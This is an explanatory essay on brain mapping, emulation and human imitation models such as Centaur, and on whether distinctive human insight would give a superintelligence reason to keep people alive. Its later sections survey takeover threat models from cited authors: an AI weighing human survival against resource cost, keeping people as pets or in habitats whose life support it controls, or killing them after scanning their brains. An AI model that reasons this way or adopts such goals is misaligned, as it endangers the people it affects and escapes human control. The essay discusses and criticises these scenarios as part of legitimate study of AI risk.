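More than 1,000 neurons carry commands from a real fly's brain to its body. In its brain model, Eon Systems reads only a few of them, including two for turning and one for walking speed, and compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals. The model exchanges signals with the body every 15 milliseconds. Signals from the eyes enter the model, but Eon calls them "decorative" because they barely affect what the fly does.

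A real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it is hungry, but the virtual fly has hardly any internal state that could change its response. It also doesn't learn, because its experiences don't change its connections. The lack of learning is the most important omission for the question of human insight, because mathematicians whose brains couldn't change would be unable to build on what they had worked out earlier the same day.

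### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* that a realistic walk proves little. They connected a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. They fed signals from the body's 148 sensors into the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs.

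The result walked much like a real fly, although worms have no legs. All the learning had taken place in the added network. Brunton and colleagues think a randomly connected network could have worked as well as the worm brain.

Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the same might be true of Eon's fly. The company had not published enough detail to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random network. Shiu largely accepted the criticism, saying that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" might be a better name.

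The fly's grooming and feeding are better evidence than its walk, because experiments on real flies had already tested the circuits behind them. The neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley suggests putting a randomly wired brain in the same body as a check. Researchers could learn nothing about the fly's own wiring from any behaviour that also appeared with the random wiring.

### From a fly to a person

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 500,000 times as many as the male fly's nervous system. The table shows how far mapping has progressed, using figures mostly from Zanichelli and colleagues. The last column gives the storage needed for images of the whole brain (for the worm, the whole body) sharp enough to trace every connection.

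| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Storage in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | Complete | 4–12 |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | Complete | 80 |
| Mouse | 70 million | A cubic millimetre, partly checked | 1 million |
| Person | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | 2–2.8 billion |

The mouse is the next big step. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would take up to 17 years, and that human checking alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons, a physician who led the work on the brain emulation report, thinks new methods could cut this to about five years and $100 million. One method swells the brain tissue to 20 times its size, with a material like the absorbent in nappies, so that the connections are visible under an ordinary light microscope. Another gives each neuron its own colour. A tracing program from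 Google reduces the human checking about eightyfold.

Swelling the tissue also helps with molecular detail. Electron microscope images show little about which chemicals a neuron uses or which receptors it has, but dyes can mark particular proteins in the swollen tissue. Nobody knows how many proteins a faithful model would have to include, though Schons mentions that it might be hundreds.

Finding out what the neurons do is harder. To set the strength of each connection, researchers need recordings from living brains, and nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons and about one million of the mouse's 70 million. For large brains, researchers will probably have to infer how a neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. They hope to learn how to do this by studying small animals such as the larval zebrafish.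 One team recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish and then scanned its brain.

Computing power is less of an obstacle. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of the speed of a real brain. But they had to guess most of the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation had as many neurons as a human brain but wasn't a copy of one.

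Schons expects an accurate model of a fly or young fish brain within three to eight years. Optimistically, the first human one would arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but Schons adds that it could take 20 to 50 years longer and cost ten times as much. Even the optimistic figure assumes that prices keep falling, since the wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at expected near-term prices. In *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, an Allen Institute article, Muir (2026) reports that human brain emulation might happen "in our lifetime". These forecasts come from people in the field, who have reason to be hopeful. Forty years after the worm's connectome appeared, there is still no complete working model of the animal, partly because it wriggles too much for anyone to record all its neurons.

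Researchers could give a machine human-like insight in three ways. They could find the principles by which brains learn and build them into AI, copy a brain without understanding how it thinks, or train a program to imitate what people do. Each would affect the argument for distinctive human insight differently.

### Building the brain's principles into AI

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, argues that researchers could find the brain's learning rules without understanding what any particular brain has learned. Similarly, engineers understand the short program that trains an artificial network, but not the billions of numbers that training produces.

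Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The larger part, which includes the cortex, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume and starts out with almost no useful knowledge. The smaller part, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains inborn drives such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for company. It sends signals that steer what the larger part learns. Byrnes expects researchers to be able to build an AI on these principles before they can copy a whole human brain.

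The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has a similar view of where to look. In a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, he proposed that different parts of the brain learn by improving their performance on different goals, and that these goals change as a child grows. For example, a baby might first learn to notice anything that looks like a face, and then use faces to learn whom to trust. If this is right, people may learn from few examples because evolution gave them a good series of goals, and engineers could copy the series once they knew it.

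An AI built on the brain's principles would not differ from people in the way that premise 1 describes. People's ability to learn from little data is one of their clearest remaining advantages, and the AI would have it too, along with more memory and speed. Such an AI would show that the difference had been one of degree.

The AI still would not immediately have every human idea. Two sisters with the same learning rules may become a lawyer and a beekeeper, and each will notice things the other misses. An AI with human learning rules but different drives and no childhood might be as unlike both of them as today's models are. Engineers could add human-like drives, a body and an upbringing, which would take more work but not a new kind of machine.

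AI may also never need the brain's principles. Woods (2026) recalls in *Using Deep Learning to Uncover the Brain* that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, argued in 2017 that understanding brains better could be vital to building intelligent machines. Language models then learned to converse without that understanding. According to Christopher Wang, a graduate student at MIT, Hassabis and others have since backed away from that position.

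### Copying a brain without understanding it

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which gives the same outputs as a brain, from an emulation, which produces them by the same internal steps. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions well. But if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent something, while an emulation would recall the event or report that it couldn't.

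Whole brain emulation still requires some understanding. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* separates scanning a particular brain to find its connections and their strengths from working out the rules by which neurons compute and change. Neither task requires anyone to know how the brain has ideas. In the same way, a watchmaker who knows how gears and springs behave could copy an unfamiliar watch gear by gear without knowing why its maker chose that arrangement.

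A faithful emulation of a person would keep the human way of thinking, along with that person's memories, tastes and blind spots. Once running the emulation was affordable, the AI could get human ideas without asking a living human, so premise 4 would be false even if it had been true before. This would hold even if the emulation were conscious and counted as a person.

A day's thought would take four months at the speed of the Fudan simulation. At 100 times the speed of a real brain, a year's thought would take less than four days, and 1,000 copies could do 100,000 years of thinking in a year. But the copies would all think alike at first, so they would miss more ideas than a thousand different people would. If the original mathematician disliked geometry, for example, the copies would be likely to neglect the same geometric proof.

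Living people could therefore remain valuable for their variety even after someone had copied one of them. Scanning more brains would also be expensive, since Schons estimates that each further human connectome would initially cost tens of billions of dollars. Schons expects the first emulations to combine data from many brains instead of preserving one person's memories and personality. An AI might create variety more cheaply by giving copies different educations or slightly changing their connections. Nobody knows how closely this would match the variety among real people.

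### Imitating people from data

Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, the best-known attempt to imitate human thinking from data, in *Nature* in July 2025. The model is designed to predict what people will do in psychology experiments. The researchers first described 160 experiments in plain text, including what each person saw and chose. The descriptions covered more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, remembering lists and learning which of two slot machines pays better.

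They then trained Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers, to predict each choice from the text before it. They kept those numbers fixed and trained an added set about 0.15% as large, which took about five days on a single high-end chip.

Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than the original language model did. It also beat models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks, in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them. It kept its lead when they changed a task's story from spaceships to flying carpets, added a third slot machine to a game that had always had two, or tested it on logic problems unlike anything in its training data. Its internal patterns also became better at predicting people's brain scans, although it had never trained on any.

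Critics doubt that this amounts to a model of human thought. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually manage about seven, and that it gave reaction times as short as one millisecond. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions from some of the tasks, or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the same letter. Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in the earlier answers rather than on understanding the task.

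These results show that Centaur is a simulation and not an emulation, so we can't use it to learn whether a machine could think in a human way. That matters less for premise 4, because if a program could predict what people would suggest, asking them would add little, however differently from people it worked.

But Centaur predicts common choices from a short list of options, and an insight is usually a rare response to an open question. Suppose one mathematician in 10,000 would think of a certain analogy. A program that perfectly imitated the average mathematician's choices would never suggest it. One that imitated the whole range might, but only about once in 10,000 attempts. The AI would then need a way to recognise a good idea among thousands of ordinary ones. In mathematics a proof checker could help, but in medicine the search might be useless.

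Stanford University is trying to get more information from each person by measuring brains as well as behaviour. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that in a project announced on 2 November, researchers plan to record about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, and use the recordings to train an AI model. The article adds that it is still unclear whether the plan is feasible and how useful the result would be.

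The project combines two types of scanner. One tracks blood flow to within about a millimetre but is slow, and the other distinguishes changes in the brain's magnetic fields thousandths of a second apart but locates them poorly. In the first experiments, people will watch and listen to everyday scenes, answer questions that test their memory, and describe what they experienced (Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, *Stanford Digital Brain Project*, 2026). On 11 November, the team was still waiting for ethical approval to recruit them (Chan, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, 2026).

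A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 neurons, so even the sharper scanner blurs thousands of them together. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute hopes that a model that has to match both scanners' recordings and people's behaviour will reveal finer detail than either scanner records, a hypothesis the project will test. *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (Bai, 2025) describes an encouraging precedent in mice, a model that predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images. But the researchers had recordings from the neurons themselves, which the Stanford scanners can't provide.

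Even if the Stanford project succeeds, its model will be closer to Centaur than to an emulation. It might predict which brain regions become active when someone hears a joke, but a superintelligence would gain little insight from that.

### What a failed copy would show

If researchers copied a human brain in great detail and the copy still couldn't reason as people do, that would be evidence for a difference in kind. It would also make it more plausible that the brain does something computation can't. The strength of this evidence would depend on whether anything was missing from the copy.

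Someone might start out giving such theories a 1% chance and think a copy would fail 95% of the time if they were true. If they are false, a copy might still fail because its makers left out a hormone or misjudged some connections. If the chance of such a failure is 20%, seeing the copy fail raises the probability of a difference in kind from 1% to about 5%. If the makers have tested the copy so thoroughly that the chance of such a failure is just 1%, seeing it fail raises the probability of a difference in kind to 49%.

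Researchers are a long way from tests that thorough. Zanichelli and colleagues complain that the field has no standard way to judge an emulation. They want tests that include behaviour and responses to deliberate interference with the brain. With a human emulation, researchers could check single neurons, then small circuits, and then ordinary abilities such as reading and learning a card game. If all of these matched the original person and only mathematical insight was missing, a hormone left out of the emulation would be an unlikely explanation.

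Copying the fly brain could provide some evidence sooner. Fly neurons contain microtubules, as human neurons do, so a computer model that reproduced everything a fly does, including its learning, would count somewhat against the idea that microtubules do something no computer can. Defenders of the idea could reply that only human brains use microtubules in this way. Even a convincing failure to copy a brain on a computer would not prove that humans would keep distinctive insight, because engineers might build a machine that used the missing physical process.

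### Whether a superintelligence would copy brains

A superintelligence could probably do the intellectual part of this work much faster than people. It could design microscopes, trace neurons and work out how a neuron's molecules affect its firing. But it would still need tissue, laboratories and time for chemical reactions. Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process, both because of these physical requirements and because a delay at any one of dozens of steps holds up the rest.

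Suppose the project would take people 20 years, half of it thinking and half laboratory work. If an AI did the thinking 1,000 times faster and the laboratory work twice as fast, it would take about five years, nearly all of it in the laboratory. Better methods could shorten the laboratory work further, since the estimate for a mouse connectome has already fallen from 17 years to five.

Whether the AI would bother to emulate a human brain depends partly on cost. Schons estimates that an emulation with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips, even before allowing for delays in moving data between them. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour, or 400 times as much as a mathematician who charges $100 an hour. If computing prices halved every two years, the emulation would match the mathematician's fee after about 17 years. Until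 then, the AI could get the same ideas for less by asking living people, unless it needed them faster than people could think.

The AI would also have easier options than emulation. It could read what people have written, train imitators like Centaur, or give a copy of itself a smaller memory and human-like drives. It would have reason to copy brains only if people kept solving problems it could not and none of these methods closed the gap.

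## Whether distinctive insight would give a superintelligence a reason to keep people alive

If a superintelligence lacked some human ideas and could not copy the brains that produce them, it would seem to have a reason to protect people. In a post called *Wanted*, Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI risk, asked readers for such arguments, in which an AI would lose something irreplaceable by destroying people. Sotala set aside the economic argument that the AI would gain more by trading with them. That argument doesn't require distinctive insight, because trade can benefit both sides even when one is worse at everything.

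### Three versions of the hope

In one version of the argument, people are valuable to a superintelligence because they are hard to predict. *AI Needs Us?*, an essay on an online forum, assumes a superintelligence that wants to learn as much as possible. The AI's model of humanity would leave things out, and small omissions can matter. To predict the ninth collision on a snooker table, for example, one has to allow for the gravity of a person standing beside it. Human society is far more complicated, so the AI might have to let people live their lives to find out what they would do.

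A second version of the argument treats people as an independent check on the AI, like an auditor from another firm. If an AI learned only from data its own models had generated, that data would seldom contradict the models. *Why Would a Superintelligence Want to Keep Us Around?* (2026) argues that human behaviour comes from outside the system, so it can surprise the AI when the AI's confidence is low.

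In the third version, a wise system would want other perspectives. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* argues that independent minds adapting to one another keep creating possibilities that nobody could have listed in advance, which would make an inhabited planet a rare source of knowledge. Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, made a similar case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026. He argued that understanding the universe takes more kinds of intelligence as well as more of it, and that an AI that killed everyone could build only a few more robots and would lose "the information associated with humanity".

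Unpredictability alone is a poor reason to keep people alive, because a coin toss is also unpredictable and takes fewer resources. A reader of *AI Needs Us?* pointed out that the only way to learn more digits of pi is to compute them, so an AI that valued all new information might turn people into computers to calculate more of them. The author replied that a superintelligence would prefer to study more complex things. That may be true, but it is a further assumption about the AI's goals. The other two versions of the argument are stronger because they depend on people noticing things that the AI has missed.

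### Yudkowsky and Soares's reply

In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that people tend to start from a pleasant outcome and then look for reasons why an AI would want it. They recommend starting from the AI's goal and asking what would achieve it most efficiently. They cite chess teams and doctors who use AI as early signs that people hinder AI, although the record in both fields is more mixed than they suggest.

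They then grant, for the sake of argument, that varied advice would help a superintelligence, but argue that it could get better advice by designing many kinds of AI mind. These could be "far more diverse than humans" and use much less energy. Patel raised a similar objection when he interviewed Musk on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Musk had compared people only with extra copies of the same robot, and Patel suggested that an AI could make a million varieties of robot.

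Even if people were the best source of something, the people alive today might not be. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry and for some reason regards human bodies as the finest example of it. The AI could clone the most symmetrical person and store the clones using as few resources as possible. People have treated chickens similarly. Farmers bred hens to lay faster and kept them in miserable conditions, and some chickens bred for meat have breasts so large that they can't walk.

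A superintelligence may also stop needing human insight, just as people may stop needing cows for beef. Several companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed there will be far fewer cows. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI would keep people alive and well only if it cared about them "at least a little".

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the philosopher Heylighen (2026) disputes the idea that an AI would pursue one goal as efficiently as possible. He argues that real goals involve keeping many connected things within acceptable limits, and that no physical computer could work out a complete score for every possible outcome. If he is right, a superintelligence would have less reason to turn the whole planet into factories. But it wouldn't follow that it had a reason to keep people alive, since even modest goals could involve getting rid of them.

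Heylighen also argues that language models have no drives of their own and take their goals from users. If that were also true of a superintelligence, people's survival would depend mainly on what its users asked for, and the AI's need for human ideas would hardly matter.

### Whether an AI could design minds without its own blind spots

The reply depends on the AI being able to make minds that notice what it misses. The AI wouldn't need a list of what it has overlooked to do this. The people who built AlphaZero did not know what chess ideas it would find, and the program that exposed KataGo's weakness learned only by trying to win.

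An AI could also leave new minds to develop without its guidance. Edge's *Another Kind Of Diversity* proposes creating "Far AIs" that educate themselves in places such as the surface of the Moon or the bottom of an ocean trench. They would face problems so unlike ours that they might form concepts people find hard to grasp. The proposal is meant to benefit people, but a superintelligence could use the same method to get advice unlike its own.

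The best counterargument is that an AI designing new minds still decides which ones to keep. Suppose the AI can't recognise a certain kind of mistake. If one of its new minds keeps reporting that mistake, the AI may conclude that the mind is faulty and switch it off. The minds it keeps might then all share its blind spot, however varied the original designs were.

Suppose an AI has 1,000 blind spots and builds 100 new minds, each of which independently notices 5% of them. Together they would miss only about 6. But if all 100 minds inherited the same 50 blind spots, those 50 would remain even if the AI built a million more minds like them. People who noticed a tenth of those 50 would contribute five insights that the AI could not get by building more such minds.

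This helps people only if the AI would believe them. An AI that dismissed its own critic as faulty would probably dismiss a human who made the same complaint. If an experiment or a proof could settle the dispute, it would support the AI's critic as well as the human. People are also not entirely independent of today's AI systems, because those systems learn largely from human writing.

Today's models are similar, which suggests that building more models doesn't by itself produce variety. The similarity is weaker evidence about whether developers could create variety deliberately, because they have had little reason to make their models make different mistakes. The Go program KataGo is a bigger problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's side, because its known weakness survived even a change of architecture.

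Nobody can promise that the minds an AI designs would be free of its blind spots. But Yudkowsky and Soares need to show only that the AI would find more insights by putting a given amount of resources into new minds than by putting it into people, and the AI could try many more ways of building a mind than evolution has tried with humans. Their reply is probably right about most insights, but it is weaker for errors that the AI would pass on to everything it made.

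### Keeping an original that the AI cannot yet copy

A cautious AI might keep people alive in case it needed them later. In *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) write to a future AI that neither loves nor hates people. They point out that the AI will learn much more than it knows now and may discover a use for humanity. If it kept people alive, it could still get rid of them later, but bringing them back after killing them might be difficult or impossible.

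Keeping people alive in case they later prove useful might take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. Turchin (2021), in *Message to Any Future AI*, estimates that a space station would need about 10 tons of material per person, or about 100 billion tons for everyone. That is less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter within easy reach in the solar system. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that people would one day improve the AI's results by 0.01%, the expected gain would be one part in 10 billion, at least ten times the share of matter used.

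The same calculation gives a superintelligence much less reason to leave the Earth intact for people who want to stay. Turchin estimates that the planet makes up about half of the easily available solid matter in the inner solar system, so the AI might give up billions of times more by leaving it alone than it could expect to gain. But he adds that the Earth's gravity makes it a poor place to mine, and that an AI that had spread across the galaxy would lose little by sparing one planet. The danger would be greatest early on, when the AI had few other resources.

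A reader of Miller and colleagues' letter, answering in the role of an AI with a pointless goal, said it would probably keep people alive while it was unsure of their use. But its first priority would be finding the best strategy, so its uncertainty would not protect them for long. The AI could also study people to learn how to replace them, which would shorten the time it kept them alive.

A later post, also called *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, argues that caution would not require keeping billions of people alive. Conserving sloths doesn't take a billion sloths, and a few thousand people in a space habitat could be enough. The post adds that people left free on Earth might build a rival AI, while an AI that controlled a habitat could shut off its life support. A full calculation would have to include this danger, because even a small chance of a rival could outweigh the slight gain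 in the example above.

A cautious AI would probably keep an original that it couldn't yet copy, provided that the original posed little threat. This supports the hope that distinctive insight would help keep people alive. But it gives the AI a reason to preserve only what it might later need, which could be much less than a human society.

### Four different outcomes

The claim that an AI would "keep us around" can mean several things, and each requires something more than distinctive insight:

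| Outcome | What else has to be true |
|---|---|
| People are useful for a while | The AI can't yet get the same ideas more cheaply |
| The AI keeps some people | Living people remain worth their upkeep and the risk they pose |
| The AI keeps records or scans | The information might be useful later and costs little to store |
| Humanity flourishes | The AI cares about people or needs their agreement, or the insights come only from a large, free and healthy population |

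The first outcome is the easiest to believe, because a new superintelligence might need people for many things before it had built its own laboratories and robots. But having been useful during that period would not protect people afterward.

In the second outcome, humanity would survive but not have much of a life. *Living with AGI* describes people who last only as "tightly managed pets or biological insurance". According to a reader of *Wanted* who had interviewed the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, Vinge said that if all the machines failed, people would eventually build new ones. A few scattered groups of people might be enough for that.

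Storing records would take even fewer resources. Turchin estimates that information about humanity would fit in a few milligrams of advanced computing material. He advises an AI determined to kill people to freeze or scan their brains first, so that it could restore them later. This would be better than losing everything, but most people would not call it survival. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI selling its record of Earth to distant aliens, who run copies of people in a digital zoo, and they don't consider this a happy ending.

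The claim that a superintelligence would have a reason to let people flourish needs the strongest assumptions. Its defenders can argue that good ideas come from free people who talk, travel and argue with one another, and that a frightened prisoner would produce few. This is plausible, and it would give an AI that needed insight a reason to treat some people well, though not obviously everyone. A superintelligence that needed mathematical ideas might look after mathematicians and neglect other people. One that wanted surprising behaviour might even start a famine to see how people responded.

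An ability that no computer could match would not guarantee that people flourish. Another reader of *Wanted* jokingly supposed that people have souls that can see whether statements of arithmetic are true. In this scenario, where Lucas and Penrose are right about the human mind, the machines keep people in "truth farms", where they spend their lives judging Gödel sentences until the machines find a way to extract the soul.

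### An AI that seeks people's agreement

All this assumes an AI that values insight only as a means. Suppose such an AI values people's ideas at *v* and the resources needed to keep people alive at *c*. It keeps them alive only while *v* is greater than *c*. If it also values their welfare at *w*, it keeps them alive while *v* + *w* is greater than *c*. If *w* alone is greater than *c*, it keeps them alive even if they never have another useful idea.

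In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) proposes an AI that would be humble, cautious and multilateral instead of deciding by such a sum. It would accept that those who disagree with it may be right, take small steps and wait to see how others reacted, and seek the support of others before acting, without manipulating them.

Schwitzgebel compares this AI to a professor teaching Immanuel Kant's philosophy. The professor could out-argue any undergraduate but can still accept that a student may be right about some passage. The students' place in the class doesn't depend on their ever correcting the professor.

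Humility alone would not protect people. Schwitzgebel notes that the professor can stay humble by imagining an expert who disagrees, and that an AI could likewise imagine another superintelligence. It might then not need human critics. Seeking agreement would protect people, but only if their agreement counted. Schwitzgebel says that those whose agreement is sought could include both people and AI systems with different designs or goals.

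If people were included in the AI's decisions, their survival would no longer depend on their usefulness. An AI that acted only on its own calculations would get rid of people if it calculated that the world would be better without them, even if everyone else thought it was wrong. A multilateral AI would have to ask people first, and they would refuse. Their refusal would count even if they had no insight to offer and couldn't find a flaw in the calculation.

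Some forms of respect would be less safe. Schwitzgebel also considers a superintelligence inspired by Daoism, which would value people as a nature lover values wild animals and let nature take its "sometimes painful course". A reader, Jared Harris, warned that such an AI might put natural beauty ahead of what people wanted, or manage them without their noticing, and Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree.

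Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of this, since they too think people would live well only if the AI cared about them. They disagree with Schwitzgebel about whether anyone can build such an AI. Schwitzgebel thinks someone probably could, though he still sees a significant chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly have goals that leave people out.
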